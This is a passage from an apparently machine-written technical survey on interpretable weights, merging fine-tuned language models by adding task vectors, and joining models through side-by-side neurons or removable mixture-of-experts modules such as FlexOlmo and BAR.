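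Most of the remaining weights are still hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for where in a text each weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied and then only where it did not. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. An editor can use such a rule to predict when a weight has an effect, but not what the effect is.

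The small circuits may also misrepresent how the model works. Jacob Drori replicated the main results and presents evidence in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit severely harms performance on the task, so its parts matter, but they acknowledge that freezing everything else at its average is an imperfect test. Someone who relies on such a circuit to edit the model could overlook parts outside it that also affect the answer.

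### Does a readable feature make a good handle?

Much of the evidence on this comes from steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations without changing its weights. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on how interpretable their features were and how well those features steered the model, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30 between the two. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that a feature labelled as regret and sadness responded to such words and made the model's text sadder, but many other features neither matched their labels nor steered as the labels suggested.

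A model can also represent something clearly without using that representation to choose its answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction in the activations separated real entities from invented ones without error, but it was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model refuse to answer. A step along the first direction therefore moves only 12% as far along the second. For output format, a single direction worked for both detection and control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in Gemma, where researchers could read a signal about earlier gains and losses but could not use it to steer the model's choices.

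Some of these failures may occur because the change is made too late in the network. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that steering tends to work best in earlier layers than reading does. By the layer where a signal is easiest to read, the model may be about to turn it into a word, which leaves few layers for a change to take effect. One model didn't fit this explanation well, because steering it worked best in late layers.

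Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Across many settings, steering worked better for concepts whose positive and negative examples were clearly separated in the activations. This doesn't contradict the entity result, since a strong correlation allows exceptions. The correlation also concerns how well examples separate, not whether a person can interpret a feature.

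Oskin's experiments bear more directly on editing because they changed weights. Editing a unit tended to cause more side effects if its output matched a recognizable category of words (a rank correlation of 0.48) and fewer if its values stayed close to 0 or 1 (−0.56). Depth may account for part of the second result, because the units with the worst side effects were mostly in the first layer. Still, someone editing this model would do better to choose units whose values stay close to 0 or 1 than units whose output a person can easily name.

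## Merging models by adding their weight changes

Model merging starts from several networks that people have already trained for different purposes. Suppose one team fine-tunes a language model on mathematics and another fine-tunes the same model on code. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θᵢ the weights after training on task i, the task vector is

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

It has one number for every weight, which records how far fine-tuning moved that weight. The merged model adds scaled task vectors to the original weights:

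θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

With a single task vector and λ = 1, this gives the fine-tuned model. With K vectors and every λ equal to 1/K, it gives the plain average of the K fine-tuned models. The merged model is no larger than any of them and needs no further training.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues called this task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). By adding several task vectors, they got one model that could do all the tasks. In some cases, it did a task better than the model fine-tuned on that task alone. They also subtracted task vectors and combined them into analogies.

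### Why the models need a common start

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If W_in produces the neurons' activations and W_out reads them, then for any permutation matrix P, which only reorders, the change

W_in → P·W_in, W_out → W_out·Pᵀ

leaves the layer's output exactly the same. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and Pᵀ undoes the reordering. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a network with L hidden layers of n neurons has (n!)^L such equivalent versions.

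Averaging two of these versions can destroy what both of them know. In network A, one neuron links Nigeria to Abuja and the next links Ghana to Accra, so W_in and W_out are both the identity matrix. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order. Both networks answer correctly, but their average has

W_in = W_out = ½ [1 1; 1 1]

Given Nigeria, (1, 0), the averaged network outputs (½, ½), an equal blend of Abuja and Accra. It gives the same output for Ghana.

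Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so a given neuron still does roughly the same job in every fine-tuned copy. Song and Zheng also give a bound on the cost of averaging two models:

L(average) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (M/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L is the loss and M limits how sharply it curves. Models that have stayed close together are therefore safe to average. Models that started from different random weights are usually far apart, even if they compute the same thing.

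Researchers can try to put the neurons of different networks in a common order by matching those that play similar roles, though the matched activations may still differ in scale and need correcting. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, introduces a method that aligns several networks at once. Language models pretrained separately, such as one per language, would also need matching. Checkpoints from a single pretraining run don't need it, and *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging them improved models, the largest of which had more than 100 billion parameters.

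### When the changes add up

For two tasks, expand one output f of the merged model around the original weights:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + λ₁Jτ₁ + λ₂Jτ₂ + ½λ₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½λ₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

J holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and H holds the second derivatives. Every term except the last, called the cross term, involves only one task vector, so it has the same effect whether or not the other vector is added.

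Cross terms arise because each layer feeds into the next. A simple example is a network that computes y = w₂w₁x, with both weights at 1. If one task raises w₁ to 1.1 and another raises w₂ to 1.1, each change alone gives 1.1x. Adding the two effects predicts 1.2x, but the merged network gives 1.21x. If each task doubles its weight instead, the prediction is 3x and the merged network gives 4x.

Even without cross terms, a merge can fail if Jτ₂ is large on task 1's inputs, because adding the task vector for task 2 then changes the model's outputs on those inputs. To avoid this interference, each task vector must change the outputs only on its own task's inputs, a property called weight disentanglement.

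Crisostomi gives a reason to expect addition to work at least early in training. If fine-tuning consisted of one gradient step with learning rate η, each task vector would be −η∇Lᵢ(θ₀). Their sum would be one training step on all the tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and after the first, each model computes its gradients at a different point.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured how soon this breaks down. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on six image tasks, then added a fifth of one task's vector to a model fine-tuned on another task. First derivatives taken at that fine-tuned model predicted the change in its outputs well (average cosine similarity 0.95), but derivatives taken at θ₀ predicted it very poorly (0.12). The effect of one task vector therefore depended heavily on whether the other was already present, which means the cross term was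 large. Most of this dependence developed within the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning. In their smaller tests on language models, derivatives at θ₀ still had some predictive value.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are close to a sum of the features of models with one task vector each. But this result is about whole feature vectors, which can be very similar even when the changes in them are not, because the models share most of each vector.

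### Agreement and cancellation

Consider three weights, a, b and c, and two task vectors:

τ₁ = (2, 3, 4), τ₂ = (2, −3, 0)

Their average is (2, 0, 2). Both tasks change weight a by the same amount, so the average keeps that change in full. Their changes to weight b cancel. Only task 1 changes weight c, and the average keeps half of that change.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, define interference at each weight as the variance of the changes across the models, which is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. For the three weights here, it is 0, 9 and 4. The paper separates cancellation, as on weight b, from one-sided drift, as on weight c, which may hold something that only one model has learned.

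Adding the vectors in full gives (4, 0, 4). This fixes weight c for task 1 but doubles the change to weight a, and the changes to weight b still cancel, so no single λ suits all three weights.

How much any of this hurts depends on how sensitive each task is to each weight. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, shows that near a well-trained model the extra loss on task k is about

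½ dᵀH_k d, with d = θ − θ_k

where H_k holds the second derivatives of that task's loss. If both vectors are added in full, d for task 1 is simply τ₂ = (2, −3, 0). With the identity matrix as H₁, the extra loss is ½(4 + 9) = 6.5. If task 1's loss doesn't depend on weight b, it is only 2. In this case the damage to task 1 doesn't depend on whether the two vectors agree, only on how far τ₂ moves the weights that task 1 needs.

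### Four kinds of repair

TIES, a method from 2023, treats interference as a conflict at single weights:

1. In each task vector, set all but the largest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.

Suppose that task 2 had changed weight b by −2 instead of −3. Plain averaging would leave a change of 0.5, while TIES would discard the −2 and change b by 3. TIES would also change weight c by 4, since it leaves zeros out of the average. TIES is based on the assumptions that small changes are dispensable and that, when tasks change a weight in opposite directions, keeping one direction is better than averaging the two. The task whose direction is discarded gets a change in the wrong direction.

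DARE assumes that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant. It deletes a random share p of them, so two tasks rarely change the same weight, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average effect the same. But this makes each remaining change much larger, by a factor of ten when 90% are deleted.

Crisostomi's thesis also describes Task Singular Vectors, a method for reducing the interference that arises when different tasks' weight changes have overlapping directions. A task vector's entries for one layer form a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into rank-one parts. Most of these matrices have only a few strong parts. The method keeps those and adjusts them so that directions from different tasks overlap less. But even if the directions are perpendicular, a real input for task 1 can have a component along one of task 2's input directions.

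Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, instead change each model before merging, training it to keep its predictions on its own task and return to the original model's predictions on inputs from the other tasks. This targets the damage that a task vector does by itself, but doesn't rule out cross terms.

In one test, they added the full task vectors of seven other models to an image model that read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 41.0% with the ordinary vectors but only to 94.9% with the adapted ones. When they merged language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by up to 2.9%. The method needs unlabelled inputs from every task, so it doesn't suit someone who has only the weights or doesn't yet know which models they will combine.

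### Some tasks fail with every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues tested five merging methods on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (March 2026). They fine-tuned each model separately on eight language-understanding tasks and merged the eight fine-tuned versions. With DARE, the merged models lost between 21% and 66% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average. With the other four methods, including TIES and plain averaging, they lost between 13% and 34%.

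The loss depended strongly on the task, which the averages do not show. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging lowered accuracy on a sentiment task only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but on WNLI, a two-choice test about pronouns, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. That is far below chance, so the merged model must have been systematically wrong or failed to answer in the expected form. The choice of merging method had no statistically significant effect on the loss.

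The researchers then merged the task models in pairs and looked for a measure that could predict the losses. Four measures of conflict between the weight changes, including opposite signs and cosine similarity, did not correlate significantly with the losses. The distance between the models' internal states on the same inputs did correlate significantly for every merging method except DARE. The 28 pairs come from only eight tasks, so they are not independent, but the result still weakens the case for repairs based only on signs or angles. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) also found low similarity between the weight changes for different languages, even for English and German, so nearly perpendicular weight changes may be too common to be of much use in predicting losses.

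Cao and colleagues explain the losses geometrically. If two models' internal states are a distance Δ apart, any merged state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. This bound is correct, but two states can differ and still produce the same answer. Their theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models keeps a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with collapse.

### Merged translators

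Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, found a case in which the type of task decides whether merging works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately to translate between English and each of four Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu), using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per language. They then merged the four models that translate into English and, separately, the four that translate from it. The average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

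| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Merged, four methods | 21.4–22.1 | 0.3–3.6 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Each fine-tuned model on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |

When the models all wrote English, merging doubled the original score and beat joint training, though it lost a third of what the separate models could do. When each model wrote a different language, two of the four methods left the merged model much worse than the original was before any fine-tuning.

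Merging only two models, one for each direction of the same language pair, also greatly reduced translation quality. The best method kept about a third of the score for English to Hindi and less than a tenth for English to Tamil. Translation into English lost much less of its score.

Gain and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models use largely the same neurons, but that training changes the upper layers, which produce the output, in incompatible ways. When they put back the upper layers for the right target language, translation improved.

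The scores of the separate models suggest that the conflict was over which language to write. The original model scored 1.8 from English to Bengali, and the one fine-tuned on Hindi scored 0.3, probably because it had learned to write Hindi whatever the request. Four task vectors that all push the model towards English agree on this point, as they do on weight a in the example above, but vectors that push it towards four different languages conflict.

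Other merges across languages have worked. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) fine-tuned six models, each on general and safety data in one language, and merged them. The merged model did up to 6.6% better on safety and up to 3.8% better on general performance than a model trained on the mixed data. But merging only three of the languages gave about 6% better general performance than merging all six.

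*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, which covers models with 1 to 64 billion parameters, reports that larger models also merge better, as do models fine-tuned from a base that already performs well without examples. Gain and colleagues' model was a hard case on both counts, since it had only 3 billion parameters and could barely write the four languages to begin with.

### Can anyone predict a collapse?

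Lee and colleagues turned their variance measure into a score that needs only the weights:

score = c · √(I/K)

I is the average interference over the MLP weights, K is the number of models, and c is the strength with which the merge applies the averaged task vector. They compared 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, and the other 15 stayed near or above the original model. A threshold of 1.9 (in thousandths) caught five of the seven and raised no false alarms. With the threshold fixed, the researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges, most of them among these 22, before testing them, and 12 predictions were right. Some of the results, with average accuracy on six tests in percent, were:

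| Merge | Score (thousandths) | Original model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and code | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code and code-instruct | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, maths and chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1-Distill and Tulu-3 | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |

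PRISM, the researchers' own fix, averages the task vectors and then removes or shrinks every change that is small compared with the layer's interference.

The score separates the two groups, but probably not because it measures conflict. The raw size of the task vectors separated them about as well, while measures of sign disagreement differed in the opposite direction from what conflict would predict. The merge of the two code models collapsed even though their changes largely agree, which puts the merge roughly halfway between the original model and a code model. The main experiments also left the attention layers at their original values, which may have added to the damage.

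Moayedikia's results agree with this reading. In a small transformer study with three training runs, the curvature-based measure was correlated with the damage from merging, but no more strongly than the plain length of d. The findings also do not contradict those of Cao and colleagues, because their four measures of weight conflict were ratios and angles, which leave out the absolute size of the changes.

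If the size of the weight changes is the main problem, longer training should make models harder to merge. Lee and colleagues tested this by further training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After each copy had trained on a billion words or word fragments, merging them did no harm. More training at five times the learning rate improved each copy in its own field, but a simple average of their weights then scored 20.3 points below the original model.

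### Are cross terms to blame?

Many researchers measure interference by how far a merged model departs from the sum of its task vectors' separate effects. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether this departure causes collapse. For each prompt, Zhu recorded the internal state h in the original model, in two models with one task vector each (A or B), and in the model with both. The cross term at a given layer is

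I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

Subtracting I from the merged model's state leaves exactly the sum of the two separate effects. In working merges of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this subtraction removed about 19% of the interaction visible in the output. When Zhu subtracted I in an early layer, later layers rebuilt it almost completely.

Removing the cross term from collapsed merges recovered little or nothing. One collapsed model's score on code stayed at exactly 0.40, and a 7-billion-parameter model recovered at most 4% of its loss. The damage therefore came mainly from the individual effects of the task vectors, which Ramesh and colleagues also try to limit. However, Hidekel and Raviv found much larger cross terms in image models, so the cross term may account for more of the damage there.

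Measures based on the model's output also failed to identify the better merging methods. In the small model, TIES had the most measured interference but preserved the model's behaviour best. In the larger model, measured interference hardly differed between methods. The distance that the internal states had moved ranked four methods almost perfectly at both sizes. This evidence is limited because it covers only four methods, and only one of three training runs of the larger model met Zhu's criterion for collapse. But Cao and colleagues also found that internal states predict losses better than conflicts between weights do.

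### What a merge passes on

A task vector contains everything that a fine-tuning run changed, including behaviors nobody wanted to transfer, such as always answering in Hindi. The coefficient λ scales all of these changes together. TIES and Task Singular Vectors select parts of a task vector, but by size or direction rather than by meaning.

A merged model can avoid collapse without inheriting the skills of the models that went into it. For the maths and code merge, PRISM's total change was only 2.2% as large as the plain average's. Shrinking the plain average's change to the same size, with no other repair, kept the average score across the six tests just as close to the original model's. The PRISM model scored 30.2% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 53.6% for the maths model that went into it. It kept more of the coding ability, scoring 51.2% on one test compared with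 the code model's 59.8%.

This makes merging a poor tool for moving a single fact or rule. Suppose one model has learned from recent text that Nigeria's capital is Abuja, and an editor wants to pass only that fact to a model that still answers "Lagos". The task vector contains the correction, but the same numbers also encode everything else the model learned from that text. Merging also doesn't reveal when two fine-tuned models disagree about the capital. In a fact memory, the contradiction would appear as two entries under one key. Merging adds the weight changes together, so the editor has to query the merged model to find out which answer it gives.

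## Joining models while keeping their parts separate

Adding task vectors puts what several models have learned into the same set of weights. The alternative is to build a larger model in which each source keeps its own neurons. This avoids some of the damage that merging does, but it still requires a way to determine how much each source contributes to a given answer.

### Two layers side by side

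An MLP layer is a sum over its neurons, Σ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ. Suppose someone puts all the neurons of layers A and B into one wider layer. The sum now runs over both lists, so

MLP_AB(x) = MLP_A(x) + MLP_B(x)

This holds for every input and any order of neurons, whether or not a person can interpret them. When asked about Nigeria, the average of two small networks with the same neurons in opposite orders gave an equal blend of Abuja and Accra. Placed side by side, the same two networks output (2, 0), which is the right answer, Abuja, at twice the strength.

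The doubling causes trouble when both layers started as copies of a base layer M₀. If fine-tuning changed their outputs by Δ_A and Δ_B, then

MLP_AB = 2M₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B

and everything inherited from the base counts twice. Halving the sum gives M₀ + ½(Δ_A + Δ_B), which counts the base once but keeps only half of what each copy learned. For a single layer there is an exact remedy. Adding a third copy of the base layer with its outgoing weights negated leaves M₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B, but the layer is then three times its original width.

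Layer normalization has the same effect as halving. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so LN(2z) = LN(z). A network that normalizes every sum over neurons therefore isn't affected by the doubling. A standard transformer usually adds the MLP's output to the residual stream without normalizing it first, so anyone joining two of them would have to halve W_out.

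Both layers must also read from and write to the same space, so the models still need a common starting point, as they do for merging.

### The Dragon Hatchling merger

Kosowski and colleagues joined two models this way in 2025. Their architecture, the Dragon Hatchling, consists almost entirely of one large set of neurons. The model keeps a vector v of 256 numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates it in four steps:

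1. Each neuron reads v along one direction and becomes active if the result is positive. Its activation is x.
2. Attention compares the neurons active at this position with those active earlier in the text, and brings over a weighted sum a of the earlier vectors.
3. Each neuron reads a along another direction. The model sets negative results to zero and multiplies the rest by x, which gives the neuron's output y.
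4. Each neuron writes y along a third direction, and the sum over all neurons updates v.

Each neuron is three lists of 256 numbers, and every layer uses the same neurons. The 24,576 neurons contain 18.9 million weights, nearly all of the model's 19 million. The model normalizes both the attention result and the final sum, so if someone joined two identical copies, the doubling would cancel out and the joined model would behave just like one copy.

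The researchers trained a base model to translate between English and Spanish, using transcripts of the European Parliament. They made two clones and trained one on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese. Then they combined the clones by placing their neurons side by side and averaging the few remaining weights, such as the vectors for input characters. The combined model had 49,152 neurons and 38 million weights, and they tested it without further training.

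The models read and write text one byte at a time, which is roughly one letter. The losses on each language pair were (lower is better):

| Model | Spanish to English | French to English | Portuguese to English | English to Spanish | English to French | English to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| French clone | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
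| Portuguese clone | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.79 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Joined | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Joining the models barely reduced the quality of translation into English. From French, the joined model's typical probability for the right next letter was 67%, compared with 70% for the French clone. A model that writes English but ignores the source sentence has a loss of about 0.65. The joined model's loss was lower than that for all three source languages, so it was clearly translating from each of them.

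Translation from English got much worse. For French, the typical probability fell from 73% to 46%, and the joined model mixed languages, as in "C'está uma declaração clare". Kosowski and colleagues think the meaning of the source sentence mostly survived. They found that a little training on all the language pairs restored proper French, Spanish and Portuguese.

The clones' own losses suggest that this happened because each had learned to write one new language and could no longer write the others. So when a user asks for French, half of the joined model's neurons still favour Portuguese. Gain and colleagues' merged translators showed the same pattern. Keeping the neurons separate doesn't remove this conflict, because all of them still contribute to every answer.

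Kosowski and colleagues credit the success to the model's disentangled concepts. They have evidence that some of its parts are readable. In a similar model, one connection between two neurons grew stronger when a sentence mentioned a currency, in both English and French. But the concatenation formula applies to any neurons, and the architecture's normalization already compensates for the doubling. To show that readable parts matter, the researchers would need to join two transformers in a comparable way, with W_out halved, and get a worse result. They don't report that test or a comparison with a plain average of the two clones' weights. Their description of these models as "composable computer programs" is therefore based on one merger of small models with a common base.

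### One network cut into tasks

*Factorizing Knowledge in Neural Networks* starts from a single network that can do many tasks and produces parts that users can assemble as needed. Its example is an image classifier with 1,000 categories. A user may want a small classifier for only some of them, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, far too many to train one by one. The method, Knowledge Factorization, instead trains one common network and a small extra network for each task. For an image x and task j,

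z = S_C(x), tⱼ = S_j(x), answer = Hⱼ(z, tⱼ)

where S_C is the common network, S_j is the network for the task, and Hⱼ is a final layer that combines their outputs. A classifier for three categories needs the common network and three of the small ones.

Training rewards each pair of networks for reproducing the original model's answers. It also encourages the common features z to keep as much information about the image as possible, and the task features tⱼ to keep only what helps with task j. Without the limit on tⱼ, a network for recognizing cats might also learn to recognize dogs, and its owner couldn't give away one skill without the other.

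Despite its name, the method trains new networks to imitate the original one instead of factoring its weights. The parts therefore don't add up to the original network or show how it works. They fit together because they were all trained around the same common network, so there is no reason to expect a task network from another source to fit.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CNN LEGO*, extracted parts of a trained network using its original weights. For each image class, they used gradients to find the filters that raise the class's probability, then kept those filters and removed the rest. In a VGG-16 network trained on ten classes, accuracy on a group of three fell from 94.1% to 79.4%, although having fewer classes to choose from should raise accuracy. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 93.8% to 42.3%. One more pass over the training data brought both back to at least their original level.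 Larger groups from a 100-class network did better, and a group of 40 classes in VGG-16 lost no accuracy. The trained filters evidently serve several classes at once, so extracting only a few classes often lowers accuracy on them.

### Experts trained by different owners

A mixture-of-experts model has something that the Dragon Hatchling merger lacks, which is a way to choose between its parts. Each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small matrix called a router. For every token, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the k highest-scoring ones:

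y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is expert i, r(x) contains the router's scores, and the softmax turns those scores into weights that sum to one. The layer uses these weights to average its experts instead of simply adding them, which avoids counting knowledge the experts share several times.

Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted organizations to contribute experts without sharing their data, and to be able to withdraw them later. Their method has four steps:

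1. Train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public text and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public MLPs. One expert and all the attention layers stay frozen, while the other expert trains on the owner's data.
3. Each owner also trains one row of the router. It starts as the average embedding (a vector that summarizes a document's content) of a sample of the owner's documents. The public expert's row stays frozen.
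4. Stack the owners' rows into one router and put all the experts into one model.

The frozen parts keep the experts compatible, because each expert learns to work alongside the same public model. A version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 over 24 tests, compared with 46.7 for the full method. But training compares each new expert only with the public one. If a maths expert and a code expert both beat the public expert on some token, the router may not have learned which of the two is better. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each new expert's score, so that it has to beat the public expert by a margin. This raised the average by about a point.

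The main comparison used public text, maths, code and educational text:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Average of the separate models' weights | 39.6 |
| Weighted average of the separate models' predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
| Joint training on half the data, same compute | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

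Training the parts separately lowers performance compared with joint training on all the data, but by much less than merging weights does. With seven simulated private sources, the joined model averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

### Taking an expert out

Deleting an expert and its row of the router withdraws the data source it was trained on. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks. No other expert was trained on the news data, so deleting this one removes what the model learned from that data. This removes the effect of a whole collection of documents as cleanly as deleting a GRACE entry undoes a single edit.

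Deleting an expert also restores the public model's earlier answers. If only the news expert had learned that Nigeria's capital is Abuja, deleting it would make the model answer "Lagos" again. While the expert is present, the router chooses experts by the kind of text, not by which of them is right. Two experts that give different capitals can therefore both contribute, and nothing flags the contradiction.

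Withdrawing an expert protects its training data only if the data hasn't already leaked. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether they could reproduce the rest almost word for word in any of ten attempts. The joined model did so for 0.7% of the documents, a separate maths model for 1.6%, and a public model that wasn't trained on them for 0.1%. The researchers recommend a training method with formal privacy guarantees for sensitive data.

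The router could leak information too. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that each FlexOlmo owner reveals the average embedding of its private documents, and proposes mixing in embeddings of similar public documents. This is slightly overstated, because owners train that average further before sharing it.

A model's parts can be removable without having separate owners. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed FlexOlmo, also worked with UC Berkeley to build EMO, a single model with 128 experts. The experts come to specialize by subject because all the tokens in a document have to share a small pool of them. According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*, keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers performance by about one percentage point. An AE Studio press release (2026) about its joint research with Anthropic describes a model that keeps dangerous knowledge,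 such as advanced virology, in modules that developers can remove before they publish the weights. Training either model requires having all the data in one place.

### Smaller experts

FlexOlmo needs a lot of memory and compute. The version with eight experts has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the experts by storing only an approximation of how each one differs from the public expert. It subtracts each of the public expert's weight matrices W₀ from the matching expert matrix W_i and keeps the r largest components of the difference's singular value decomposition. This cut a seven-expert model from 33.3 to 10.8 billion parameters and raised its average score from 45.5 to 47.2.

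In the best version, the maths expert had a rank of 2,048, the code expert had a rank of 64, and the news expert had only a rank-one change to each matrix. Pirchert and colleagues chose each rank by its score on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, none of which tests writing news, so the result doesn't show that everything learned from 50 billion tokens of news fits into an edit the size of ROME's. In the original FlexOlmo experiments, training on news lowered the score on such benchmarks from 68.7 to 46.5, so the best rank for the news expert may be the one that retains the least of what it learned. Pirchert and colleagues also found that reasoning needs higher ranks than knowledge does, but this finding has the same problem, because several of the experts may have had little to add to the knowledge tests.

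### Experts for skills

FlexOlmo's experts learn from plain text. Teaching a finished chatbot a new skill also involves example conversations and reinforcement learning, and Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that frozen shared layers hinder this training. For instance, an expert for using software tools has to learn new special tokens. It scored 20.3 with the embeddings frozen and 46.4 when they could change.

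Their method, BAR, therefore lets experts change the shared layers in later stages of training. It then averages those layers across the experts and trains a new router on 5% of the example conversations from every field. The experts stay separate. Because training the router requires data from all the fields, BAR is less private than FlexOlmo.

The joined model kept almost all of what its experts could do:

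| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| Each expert in its own field | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | – | – |
| BAR, all experts | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Average of separate models' weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Full retraining | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

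The weight average failed so badly because long separate training had moved the models far apart. Without the longest training stage, averaging scored 36.9 overall. BAR was less successful at preserving the initial model, whose chat score fell by ten points even though its own expert stayed frozen. The separate experts had lost a similar amount, so most of this loss occurred before they were joined.

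Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the scores in most other fields by half a point or less (chat rose by 1.9). Updating this way also requires less training. If retraining on one field takes one unit of training, adding five fields one at a time takes five units with BAR but 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 with full retraining.

BAR's experts are easier to replace than to switch off. The overall score stayed at 48.2 when the model ran four of its five experts per token but fell to 38.8 with two, and the maths score fell from 56.2 to 23.4. A model with only the initial and maths experts had scored 57.9 on maths, so the maths expert has the ability, but the five-expert router doesn't reliably select that expert. Replacing the initial model would mean retraining every expert.

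### How small can a movable part be?

The methods differ in what a user can add or remove:

| Method | Movable part | What the parts must share |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Hatchling merger | A fine-tuned model | The base model |
| BAR | A skill | The initial model |
| FlexOlmo | A data source | The public model |
| Knowledge Factorization | A task | The original and the common network |

None of these methods moves just one fact or rule. An expert trained on recent news would bring the new capital of Nigeria along with everything else in the news, including its mistakes. The numpy and pandas subcomponents are much smaller, and the ones found separately largely matched those found together. But they all came from one model, so the match doesn't show that either would work in another network.

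Mathematically, an expert can be that small. An expert that adds a rank-one change and has its own row in the router is close to an ALOE edit, which adds a vector uᵢ whenever a learned gate opens. But it is harder to choose when to use such a small expert. A router only has to distinguish maths from news, and it can spread a mistake over several experts. ALOE's gate must distinguish a question about Nigeria's capital from one about its largest city, however the user phrases it, and the gate often failed to open when the wording changed.
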